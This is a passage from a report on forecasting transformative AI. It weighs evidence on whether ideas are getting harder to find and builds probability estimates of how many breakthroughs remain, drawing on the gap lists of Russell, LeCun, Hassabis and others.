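Their figures for new drugs are the closest parallel to a count of breakthroughs, because they count discoveries instead of measuring a growth rate. The paper's *Online Appendix* (2019) compares drug companies' research effort with the number of new compounds that American regulators approved. Effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per researcher fell to an eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth. Not all approvals matter equally, and only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes.

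The same appendix estimates $\beta$ for each field, with $\lambda$ set to 1. The last column here converts each $\beta$ into the increase in researchers needed to keep the same growth rate after the level doubles.

| Field | $\beta$ | Researchers needed after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| US agriculture | 1.6 | 3 times as many |
| Whole US economy | 2.5 | 5.7 times as many |
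| Corn yields, on the less favourable measure | 6.4 | 84 times as many |

Chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, but they have the mildest diminishing returns in the table. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Each doubling required 15% more researchers, which compounds to a roughly eighteenfold increase. Corn yields, by contrast, have only about doubled since 1960. So a large increase in effort doesn't show how hard the next idea will be unless we also know how much progress that effort produced.

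### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Researchers may have been trying to improve something other than the chosen measure. Crop scientists also work on resistance to pests and drought, which may not raise yields in a good year. But this would explain the corn figures only if the share of research aimed at yields had fallen by 83% to 95%. What's New Under the Sun finds this implausible, although some fall seems likely.

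Critics also object to measuring progress as a percentage. An essay on this debate in an OECD book gives an example in which crop yields rise by the same absolute amount each year, so their growth rate slows from 1.5% to 1%. If research effort stays constant, productivity would have fallen by Bloom and colleagues' measure but not by their critics'. Forecasters who count breakthroughs avoid this dispute because a count is an absolute amount.

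*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, disputes the conclusion using newer evidence. The most direct challenge is *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025). They followed American firms over 46 years and studied separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, but that growth unrelated to patenting had weakened. If they are right, part of the fall that Bloom and colleagues measured for firms and the economy has little to do with how hard discovery is. Patents are a poor measure of ideas, though, since a change in the law can change how many people file.

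Earlier estimates of the production function don't settle the question either. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists studies in which the exponent on research effort ranges from 0.1 to 0.85, and the exponent on existing knowledge from 0.02 to 1.44. The second range corresponds to values of $\beta$ from 0.98 down to −0.44, so the estimates differ even on whether past discoveries slow later growth or speed it up.

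### The argument over disruptive papers

A different kind of evidence comes from citations. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that if a paper really changes its field, later authors will cite it and stop citing the work it was built on. Their score, the CD index, is

$$CD = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k},$$

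where $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite only the original paper, $n_j$ the number that cite both it and its references, and $n_k$ the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1, for work that consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that displaces it. The average fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 78% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

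Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that most of this decline comes from faulty records. If a database has no references for a paper, $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such records are more common for older papers. Suppose 40% of old records and 4% of new ones lack references, and every other paper scores zero. The average then falls from 0.40 to 0.04 without any change in science. When Holst and colleagues accounted for these records, the reported decline largely disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains even after excluding records without references.

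This makes the size of the original decline hard to trust. Even if the decline is real, it is weak evidence of how often breakthroughs arrive. Park, Leahey and Funk also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed roughly constant while the total number published grew enormously. The average could have fallen just because most of the additional papers were routine. The constant number is the more useful finding for a forecaster, although the same missing references may have inflated some of the high scores behind it. The finding resembles the Median Group's result that AI insights had arrived at a steady rate since 1945.

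### Machine learning and software

Tamay Besiroglu applied the method of Bloom and colleagues to AI in a 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* He measured effort by the number of authors who published on each topic, and progress by results on standard tests, including 56 measures for computer vision. According to What's New Under the Sun, effort in computer vision grew about tenfold with no visible acceleration in progress, so progress per researcher must have fallen by roughly 90%. Results were similar for language and for machine learning on graphs (data about networks).

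The finding is suggestive, but both measures have problems. Someone who writes one paper counts as much as someone who works on the topic full time. Tests also have a ceiling, so a system that is already 95% accurate can't gain another ten percentage points, however good the next idea is.

The difficulty could come partly from how much people now have to learn before they can contribute. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports evidence that this "burden of knowledge" is growing in AI, but notes that more resources could offset it.

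Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research effort, $r$, in several kinds of software, measuring progress by efficiency instead of test scores. When $r$ is 1, efficiency grows as fast as research effort.

| Field | Middle estimate of $r$ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
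| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Each range is based on one estimate of how fast efficiency had been doubling and a count of authors. The ranges also depend on the production function having the right form and the number of authors being the right measure of effort, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The team had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, with 255 measurements of its progress and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of testing gives an $r$ of 2.4, but fitting the full equation gives 0.83. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions, so the team had to use a model that allows for such jumps.

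When Erdil and colleagues applied the same approach to the American economy, they could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on progress. Research effort and economic productivity had both risen so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data had about as much power to separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$ as three independent observations would have.

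Still, the computer vision estimate gives some idea of how many researchers large breakthroughs might require. To keep finding ideas worth a tenfold efficiency gain at a steady pace, a field needs $10^{1/r}$ times as many researchers for each new idea as for the last. With an $r$ of 1.4, that is about five times as many, with a 90% range of 2.6 to about 17 times. These figures assume that all efficiency gains come from breakthroughs. If small improvements and better data supply much of the gain, as they have in language models, the figures are a weaker guide to breakthroughs.

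### Three breakthroughs with growing effort

Suppose three breakthroughs remain and chance plays no part. If each takes five years at today's level of effort, all three take 15 years. If each instead needs 1.5 times the effort of the one before, they take 5, 7.5 and 11.25 years, or about 24 in total.

Now let effort grow 30% a year. The total effort by year $t$, measured in years of work at today's level, is

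$$\int_0^t 1.3^s\,ds = \frac{1.3^t - 1}{\ln 1.3}.$$

This reaches 23.75 after about 7.5 years. The breakthroughs arrive after 3.2, 5.5 and 7.5 years, so each takes less time than the one before, even though it is harder.

If effort stops growing today, the wait goes back to 24 years, longer than the simple forecast of 15. If effort grows for two more years and then levels off, the wait is 14.5 years, so about two years of growth are enough to offset the harder problems. If effort grows for two years to 1.69 times today's level and then falls to half that peak, the wait is 27 years.

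But the 7.5-year forecast has a serious problem because it assumes that the next idea needs five years of work at today's level, even though the historical rate comes from a period when effort was growing. If breakthroughs kept coming every five years while effort grew 30% a year, each one must have taken $1.3^5$, or 3.7, times as much effort as the last. The next would then need about ten years of work at today's level.

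The assumptions behind the 7.5 years also fit the past badly. If effort has always grown 30% a year, all past work adds up to only 3.8 years at today's level. The most recent breakthrough would have used 3.3 of those years, leaving too little for the one before it, which would have needed 2.2. The field would then have had enough effort for only one breakthrough in its history. Slower growth in earlier decades would allow for more breakthroughs, but anyone who uses the 1.5 should check it against past breakthroughs in this way.

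The table compares the two assumptions about difficulty.

| Future effort | Each idea takes 1.5 times the effort | Each idea takes 3.7 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 30% a year | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| Grows 10% a year | 12 years | 31 years |
| Grows 30% a year for 5 years, then stays level | 8.6 years | 54 years |
| Stays at today's level | 24 years | 191 years |

The figure of 191 years assumes that doubling the researchers doubles the pace, so it shouldn't be taken literally. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the same history of five-year gaps implies that three more ideas would take 47 years with level effort. If $\lambda$ is 0, the number of researchers never mattered, and the wait is still 15 years. All three versions fit the past equally well and predict 15 years if effort keeps growing 30% a year. As with the American productivity data, nobody can tell while effort grows steadily whether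 more people are compensating for harder problems or whether ideas arrive at the same rate regardless of how many people work on them, perhaps because they depend on cheaper compute.

So a forecaster who expects effort to keep growing as it has can reasonably use the historical rate without correction. The correction matters most if that growth speeds up or slows down. To shorten the forecast because the field is larger, they would need evidence that breakthroughs have been speeding up. Scott Alexander's landmarks are closer together after 2010, but this may be partly because people remember recent ideas better.

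Davidson's method includes a similar correction when it counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. Steady exponential growth then gives the same number of trials every year. If effort has been growing 30% a year and then levels off, the total grows by 26% in the first year but by only about 7% a year a decade later, so each year has far fewer trials.

### What could stop the growth

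Growth of 30% a year can't last very long. Over fifteen years, it would multiply today's effort by 51.

Money is the most obvious limit, and funding for AI has collapsed before. The British government cut most of its support after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and the market for expert systems failed in the late 1980s. Laboratories that depend on investors could lose funding if revenue disappoints, even if the research is going well. Governments could also restrict research, or companies could agree to slow it down.

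The field may run short of people before it runs short of money. Training a researcher takes years, so fast growth requires hiring from other fields, and those recruits may be less suited to the work on average. Bloom and colleagues allowed for a possible similar effect among college graduates by checking their results with a wage series whose annual growth is one percentage point higher. Growth in human effort could matter less if AI systems take over much of the research.

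Effort on the missing ideas could stall even while total effort grows. If new employees mostly improve existing products or scale up methods that already work, the number of people working on, say, continual learning might hardly change. Secrecy could have a similar effect, because laboratories that don't publish will repeat each other's failed experiments. Neither would show up in a count of researchers or in a laboratory's budget, so forecasters should try to estimate how many people are working on the problems on their list.

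## Listing what is still missing, and how earlier lists have fared

This report has so far mostly assumed three missing breakthroughs without naming them. To estimate the real number, a forecaster has to choose a definition of transformative AI, identify the abilities that current AI lacks, and judge how large an advance each one needs. Some lists of this kind are now old enough to check. They include gaps that closed without any new idea and omit gaps that nobody had noticed at the time.

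### From a definition to a list

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across cognitive tasks. To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of intelligence-test results. They chose ten broad abilities, adapted tests designed for people, and gave each ability 10% of the total score.

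Adam Khoja, one of the team, and Hiscott then sorted the gaps by size in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). Their categories are ordinary research, "standard breakthroughs" about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, and "paradigm shifts" as large as the transformer. The table combines the scores with their judgements.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
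| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Almost no gap left |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Ordinary research, mainly on perception |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Ordinary research |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | One standard breakthrough |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% | Ordinary research |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Ordinary research |
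| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Ordinary research |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Ordinary research |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

Decent evidence supports most of the "ordinary research" verdicts. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models gave far fewer, which suggests that known methods can reduce the problem. The evidence is weaker for the verdict on predicting how physical objects behave. The best models did only slightly better than chance when researchers showed them videos and asked whether the events were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott expected general progress to fix this too, but they had no trend to extrapolate from.

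Khoja and Hiscott thought only one gap needed a breakthrough, the storing of long-term memories, which researchers usually call continual learning. A model's connection strengths stay fixed after training. It can use whatever fits in its context window, the text and images it can process at once, but it starts afresh in the next session. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on their article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these figures.

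The forecast depends on that one breakthrough, because a model with full marks on everything else would score only 90%. A 50% chance in a little over three years implies an arrival rate of at least 0.22 a year for this idea. If the rate stayed at 0.22, the chance by the end of 2030 would be 68%, so the 80% forecast assumes that the search speeds up. Newman's count of one breakthrough in 22 months gives a much higher rate, but it covers any idea of about this size, and the next one may have nothing to do with memory.

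The definition also determines what can appear on the list. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions could be generally intelligent, however fast it is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that this psychometric definition excludes autonomous agency, the ability to pursue goals without supervision. The ten abilities also exclude physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't present the score as a predictor of automation. A forecast of transformative AI would probably have to include agency, and perhaps robotics, so "one breakthrough left" applies to a narrower target than transformative AI.

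### The entries in late 2026

Published scores haven't kept up with the models. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original study's scores, but individual entries have changed a good deal.

Reasoning about written problems no longer belongs on the list. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached the ceiling in September on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In August 2025, the article's author had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI has also proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

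Agency has improved too. The length of the coding, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that models can complete used to double every seven months, and now doubles every four. Progress is less clear on long, loosely defined work where no computer can check the result. 80,000 Hours treats this as one of the main ways AI could fall short of AGI.

Continual learning was still on Hassabis's list in May 2026. *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a set of notes in Chinese on his interviews, reports that he called very long context windows a "duct tape" solution, because a million tokens (pieces of text or image) hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, a working year of 2,000 hours would take up six billion tokens. Hassabis wants something more like the brain's hippocampus, which helps turn selected experiences into lasting memories during sleep.

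But written notes take far less space than video, and many jobs might need only good notes. Khoja and Hiscott also quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thought that ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" might be enough, such as updating a model's weights while it works. So ordinary research might supply even the missing item that appears on nearly every current list.

### Hassabis's "one or two"

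The table lists Hassabis's statements by date because he often gives both a count and a time. The times for 2024, January 2025 and June 2026 come from 80,000 Hours. The December 2025 entry comes from Teamday's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of a public conversation. He gave the next count in an interview with Big Technology, which Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) dates to 23 January. The May estimate comes from the Chinese notes.

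| Date | Breakthroughs still needed | Time to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | | Possibly as soon as 10 years |
| January 2025 | | Probably 3 to 5 years |
| December 2025 | One or two, as large as the transformer | 5 to 10 years |
| January 2026 | "Maybe" one or two | |
| May 2026 | Even odds that one or two are needed | |
| June 2026 | | A few years |

Hassabis's count of missing breakthroughs hasn't changed, but he seems to have become less sure that any are needed. Some of the wording is second-hand, so that shift could partly reflect how people summarized him. The dates have moved both earlier and later. The count and time from December 2025 imply between 0.1 and 0.4 breakthroughs a year, a range that includes the base case of 0.2.

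Hassabis and Khoja both list continual learning as missing, but they disagree about how big a breakthrough it needs. If it needs an idea as big as the transformer, a reasonable first guess at the wait is nine years, the time Alexander gives since the last such idea. If it needs an idea more like the first reasoning models, the wait might be only a few years.

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Hassabis sounds unsure whether he knows the full list, which makes his short timeline hard to justify. It suggests forecasting each research problem separately, but the problems vary in size. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the example of sample efficiency, or learning from few examples. The term covers learning to drive in a few dozen hours, settling into a new job and spotting the rule in a visual puzzle,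 which may be quite different skills. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists sample efficiency as a single problem.

That post also says language models have made no progress on any of its six problems. This is hard to accept for at least two of them, planning and reliability, because a model that plans badly or often makes mistakes can't finish long software tasks.

### A barrier that may lie beyond AGI

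Some gaps matter only for a more ambitious target than human-level AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence, which it describes as a system more capable than large organizations of people. One possible obstacle it discusses is a barrier to forming new concepts. A system with this limitation might use every idea that people already have but fail to produce one as new as natural selection was in the 1850s.

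Genewein and colleagues place this obstacle after AGI. Hassabis would have to place it before, because his definition of AGI includes invention and creativity. Whether it comes before transformative AI depends on what the forecaster expects to cause the transformation. Cheap AI workers could change the economy enormously using only existing concepts, but a century of scientific progress in a decade would probably require new ones.

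It is also uncertain whether overcoming the barrier would take a breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues describe new paradigms as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside scaling, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. They leave open how much each obstacle would slow progress. A forecaster could list concept formation with a low probability instead of counting it fully or leaving it out.

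### Russell's four breakthroughs

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, named four missing breakthroughs in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: understanding language and common sense, accumulating concepts and theories, discovering high-level actions, and managing one's own thinking. He also discussed the list in an interview with getAbstract, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*.

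Russell wanted "real, rather than superficial" understanding of language. A common test at the time gave sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and asked what was too big. GPT-4 could answer such questions, which many researchers had thought required true understanding. The transformer was two years old when Russell's book came out, so most of this improvement came from scaling, although learning from human feedback made the models much easier to use. People still argue about whether the understanding is real, but models can now largely do what Russell was waiting for, which was to read ordinary text and use what it says.

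To manage its own thinking, a system must decide which lines of thought to pursue and for how long. This did take a new idea, reasoning training, which taught models to reconsider, backtrack and try other approaches without anyone programming these tactics. The ability is still imperfect. Khoja and Hiscott noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned at length about tasks that needed hardly any thought.

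Accumulating concepts and theories is still an unsolved problem. Russell's example was the detection of gravitational waves, which depended on centuries of physics that no system could have worked out from the detector's data alone. Today's models learn much of that physics during training, but they can't keep building on it afterwards. However, companies train new models on correct solutions produced by older ones, so some knowledge accumulates from one version to the next. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the solutions.

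High-level actions are steps such as "write the introduction" that someone can use to plan the rest of a thesis before thinking about individual keystrokes. Russell wanted machines to discover useful steps of this kind themselves. With reasoning training and programs that let them use tools over many steps, models can now divide a large software project into parts and work through them. But they may have learned most of these divisions from human writing, so it is unclear how well they would find new ones in an unfamiliar field.

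A forecaster who counted all four as breakthroughs in 2019 and assumed 0.2 a year would have expected to wait until about 2039. Since then, scaling has mostly dealt with language, and one new idea has dealt with much of managing thought and part of planning. Cumulative learning is still missing. Russell deliberately avoided making such a forecast. He reminded getAbstract that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In a later essay, Russell called the breakthroughs leading to general-purpose AI "much harder to predict" than progress with existing methods.

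### LeCun's object on the table

In 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. This is obvious to people, but LeCun believed that no text anywhere explained it. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer fairly consistently within months when asked what would happen to the object, and GPT-4 answered easily.

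The claim was wrong as stated, since models trained on text did learn to answer. But LeCun meant the example to illustrate a more general ability, predicting how the physical world behaves, and one correct answer is weak evidence that a model has it. Once a question becomes famous, later models may also have been trained on discussions of it. The video test on which the best models barely beat chance came three years after the interview. In a 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that learning from video had turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

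A model's wrong answer can also mislead people about which ability it lacks. Models did worse than most people on a visual IQ test, but when researchers described the same puzzles in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models could evidently reason about the patterns but couldn't see them properly, so their low scores on the visual test point to a gap in perception, which is a separate item on the list from reasoning.

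In 2022 Scott Alexander had a similar argument about errors in AI-generated images. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* quotes a reader who thought the errors showed that the systems lacked an internal model of the world, whereas Alexander expected slightly better systems to fix most of them. Images then improved very quickly. An image generator had failed to draw otters using wifi on an aeroplane in 2022, but by 2025 a researcher could get a convincing video of them at the first attempt. This supports Alexander's prediction about the errors, but it doesn't show that scaling alone was responsible, because newer generators differ from the old ones in more than size.

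LeCun's own list in the podcast was that machines had to learn to represent the world, to reason in a way compatible with how neural networks learn, and to plan at several levels of detail. He had no idea how to solve the last one. He did not consider continual learning fundamental, and expected it to become easy, obsolete or useless once machines could learn good models of the world. If he is right, the same breakthrough would solve both continual learning and learning from video.

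| Missing ability | Who listed it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Russell | Mostly closed by scaling |
| Everyday physics, in text | LeCun | Mostly closed by scaling |
| Managing one's own thinking | Russell | Mostly closed by a new idea, reasoning training |
| Reasoning with neural networks | LeCun | Mostly closed by the same idea |
| High-level actions and plans | Both | Partly closed by the same idea |
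| Accumulating concepts | Russell | Open |
| Learning about the world from video | LeCun | Open |

Four of the seven gaps have mostly closed since 2019, and this took only one breakthrough. The sample is small and rather arbitrary, but it suggests that the number of gaps usually overestimates the number of breakthroughs needed. The remaining gaps are probably harder than average, though, because seven years of scaling have not closed them.

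### Few bottlenecks, or more to come

A list can also be too short. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines* (March 2025), Epoch AI researchers Erdil and Barnett debated how much was left and drew quite different conclusions from the same history.

Matthew Barnett saw AI as gaining broad abilities one after another: games such as Go in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. He suggested that the remaining abilities might include agency, combining different kinds of input, and robotics. He reasoned that if AI gained three abilities in about ten years and three or four remain, AI that can do everything is perhaps 10 to 15 years away.

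Ege Erdil's first objection was that this progress had needed about a billionfold increase in training compute, or roughly a thousandfold for each ability. Another thousandfold increase takes five years at the recent growth rate of 4.1× a year, but 17 years if growth slows to 1.5× a year.

Erdil also thought the list would keep growing. He argued that people had treated LeCun's common-sense questions as a central obstacle, but models learned to answer them without transforming the economy, so something else must have been missing. In 2010 someone could have said that only one or two problems remained, and they would have been badly wrong.

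Some gaps become visible only after others close. In early 2025, Anthropic's model Claude knew from online guides how to complete the video game Pokémon Red, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. Nobody could have observed this gap between knowing and doing in a model that had never learned the guides' contents. Erdil described another example, in which a model must find a password in one of 16 numbered files and pay for each file it opens. The model is told that if a file is empty, every lower-numbered file is empty too. The password must therefore be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random.

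People probably also leave ordinary abilities off these lists, because they notice skills that vary a lot from person to person, like chess, and overlook those that nearly everyone has, such as changing a plan when something goes wrong. Erdil suggested that these common skills may be especially hard for AI, since evolution has probably been refining them the longest.

Barnett had a good reply to the economic argument. If a job needs several abilities together, AI may have little effect until it acquires the last one, and then a large effect quite suddenly. Erdil accepted this. Small economic effects so far are therefore compatible with many abilities still missing or only one.

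Events since then have supported Barnett's view on speed. Erdil wanted to see a clear, rapid trend in agency before shortening his timeline, and the length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling every four months, which looks like such a trend, at least for software. His warning about hidden gaps still applies, although closing a newly noticed gap doesn't always require a breakthrough. For example, false answers became a prominent problem only after models could write fluently, and Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research to deal with them.

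### From a list to a distribution

Both errors can go into the same estimate. For each entry $i$ on the list, the forecaster writes down the probability $p_i$ that closing the gap will take a breakthrough. The number of breakthroughs needed for gaps that aren't on the list is a separate uncertain quantity, $U$. The average remaining count is then

$$E[K] = \sum_i p_i + E[U].$$

Suppose the list has three gaps, and the probability that each needs a breakthrough is 70% for continual learning, 40% for long, loosely defined work and 30% for learning about the world from video. These numbers are illustrative, but continual learning has the highest because it appears on the most lists and has changed least. With these probabilities, the expected number of breakthroughs needed for the listed gaps is 1.4, not three.

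Past lists offer little help with $U$, but comparing current ones gives a rough estimate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Two lists of gaps can be treated as the two catches. The AI Corner, a newsletter, summarized Hassabis's concerns in spring 2026 as continual learning, long-term reasoning, consistent memory and stable performance across domains. Three of these four roughly match entries on the Effective Altruism Forum's list of six, which gives an estimated total of $4 \times 6 / 3 = 8$ gaps. The two lists together contain seven, so one would be missing from both.

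That estimate is probably too low, because people who make these lists read each other's work, and no list can include a gap nobody has noticed yet. But not every unlisted gap needs a breakthrough. As a compromise, we can assume a 50% chance that the unlisted gaps need no breakthroughs, a 25% chance that they need one, a 12.5% chance that they need two, and so on. This adds one breakthrough on average.

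The judgements about listed gaps may also be linked, because several gaps could close at the same time if scaling works better than expected. The last column below represents this with two equally likely cases. The three probabilities are 40%, 10% and 10% in one case and 100%, 70% and 50% in the other, so their averages are the same as before.

| Breakthroughs needed | Listed gaps only | With unlisted gaps | With linked judgements too |
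|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| 1 | 43% | 25% | 21% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 8% | 19% | 21% |
| 4 or more | 0% | 19% | 21% |

Treating the judgements as linked rather than independent doubles the estimated chance that nothing is missing. Because the estimate is so sensitive to this assumption, one taken from a list needs a separate check.

If breakthroughs arrive at 0.2 a year and a count of zero means immediate success, the listed gaps alone give a 50% chance of having all the needed breakthroughs within five years. Allowing for unlisted gaps lowers that to 32%, and linking the judgements raises it only to 34%. In this example, the guess about unlisted gaps makes more difference than whether the listed ones get closed together.

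## Judging whether any breakthrough is still needed

The list in the worked example gave a 6% or 12% chance that nothing is missing. Most of the near-term forecast depends on this number, and the list is a shaky basis for it. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chance separately, from evidence about what present methods can do, and use the list only as a check.

The no-breakthrough route requires scaling and small improvements to produce transformative AI before money, chips or electricity run short. The models can still have many gaps, as long as ordinary work can close them.

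A claim that no more breakthroughs are needed also needs a date, because the methods in use change. Someone who thought in 2021 that GPT-3 needed only scaling was probably wrong, given how much reasoning training has added since. The same person could say today that current methods, including reasoning training, need only scaling, and be right.

### Demski and Benson-Tilsen on the missing ideas

The AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued about this in a 2025 written dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* They were forecasting superintelligence, AI that can do almost anything better than people, which is a higher bar than transformative AI. Demski initially gave a 50% to 60% chance of superintelligence by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the work AI companies were doing would produce it by then.

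Benson-Tilsen's case has four steps:

- A strong mind needs several algorithmic ideas, and a computer doesn't contain them by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge.
- Evolution found these ideas through a vast search over many kinds of design.
- People have found few of them.
- Success at familiar tasks is weak evidence that current systems contain the rest.

He concluded that nobody knows much about the date, so forecasts should be spread over a long period.

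Demski accepted that ideas are needed but thought they might be much easier to find. He also objected that the same reasoning would imply the first bridge was a long way off even if engineers were already working on it. Benson-Tilsen replied that engineers do make a bridge more likely, but that nobody can promise one within a few years without knowing what it takes and how much of that is unsolved. This is a good reply to a confident forecast of an early date, but it doesn't show that the date will be late, because someone who doesn't know how many ideas are missing also doesn't know whether any are. In the earlier example with equal chances of zero, one, three and eight missing ideas, much of the probability fell within five years.

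The argument from evolution is weaker than it first looks, because evolution searched blindly and Benson-Tilsen himself expects people to be about a million times faster than evolution. His point about feedback is better. Evolution can favour a small genetic change whose benefit appears only after twenty years of life, whereas AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks with clear results. He therefore expected AI to become strong on short, checkable tasks and weak elsewhere, which is a fair description of what has happened.

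Benson-Tilsen also argued that AI can't just pick up the missing ideas from human writing. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out their false starts, so a model that imitates their papers doesn't learn how they made their discoveries. Demski thought models could learn much of this anyway. Reasoning training doesn't need a record of how people think, and he expected it to lead models to invent useful abstractions as they worked.

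Benson-Tilsen said that most people never have an idea of the kind he meant, and that a lucky person has one. Even so, such ideas need not be rare in a large field. If one in a thousand of 20,000 researchers has such an idea during a thirty-year career, the field gets about two every three years. His other reason for doubt was that the companies weren't working on the right problems, and the size of the field doesn't change that.

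### Demski's answers, and what they support

Demski's main evidence was that companies had already changed training methods twice when the old one reached a limit. A model that only imitates human text can't get much better than the text. Learning from human feedback raised the limit to what people can recognize as good, even if they couldn't have written it. Reasoning training raised it again, to whatever a computer can check. He saw no reason companies couldn't do this a third time.

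Another participant compared this optimism to whack-a-mole, saying that new problems appear as fast as researchers solve the old ones. Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. That is true for problems that show up in small, quick experiments. Retrying helps less when an idea's benefit appears only in a very large training run, as the transformer's full advantage over LSTMs did, or when each attempt takes months in the real world.

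His third answer was that AI only has to become good enough at research to speed up the remaining work, even if it lacks some human abilities. He thought even an uncreative system would remove a major bottleneck if it could search all published AI research and quickly turn any idea into working code.

These answers are reasons to expect breakthroughs to come quickly, not reasons to think that none are still needed. The two changes of method are on most lists of breakthroughs, so they are evidence that new ideas arrive often. Unlimited retries and AI research assistants would also raise the rate. Demski put the rate of such changes at about one every two years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more within five years is 92%, and the chance of at least two is 71%.

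By the end of the exchange, Demski had lowered his estimate of the chance of superintelligence before 2030 to about 30%. He now thought it required either one or two more major changes in training, or scaling alone to produce AI capable of major innovations before the money ran out around 2028. Since he thought one or two more changes were likely to arrive, most of his remaining doubt must have been about whether they would be enough. He gave no more than a 10% chance of superintelligence if training runs grew 568-fold by July 2030 and nothing else changed. That case is stricter than the no-breakthrough route because it leaves out small improvements, but it suggests that even Demski, the more optimistic of the two, was relying mainly on new ideas.

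The two also disagreed about what a rising trend shows. Demski compared AI progress to water behind a dam, already several feet deep and rising exponentially. Benson-Tilsen answered with the example of a carriage pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight, from which someone might conclude that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but that took several new technologies.

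A graph of AI performance since 2019 includes the effects of human feedback and reasoning training. If the trend needed those ideas, a forecaster who extends it to 2030 is assuming that more like them will arrive. The forecaster can reasonably assume that, but shouldn't then use the same trend as evidence that no more ideas are needed.

### Which of their observations still hold

In 2025 Demski found that models explained textbook category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) flawlessly, but made basic mistakes once his questions went beyond the textbook. When he asked for a proof of something new, the answer usually assumed what it was meant to prove. With newer models, this error seemed only to get harder to spot. He hadn't yet tried the category theory questions on reasoning models.

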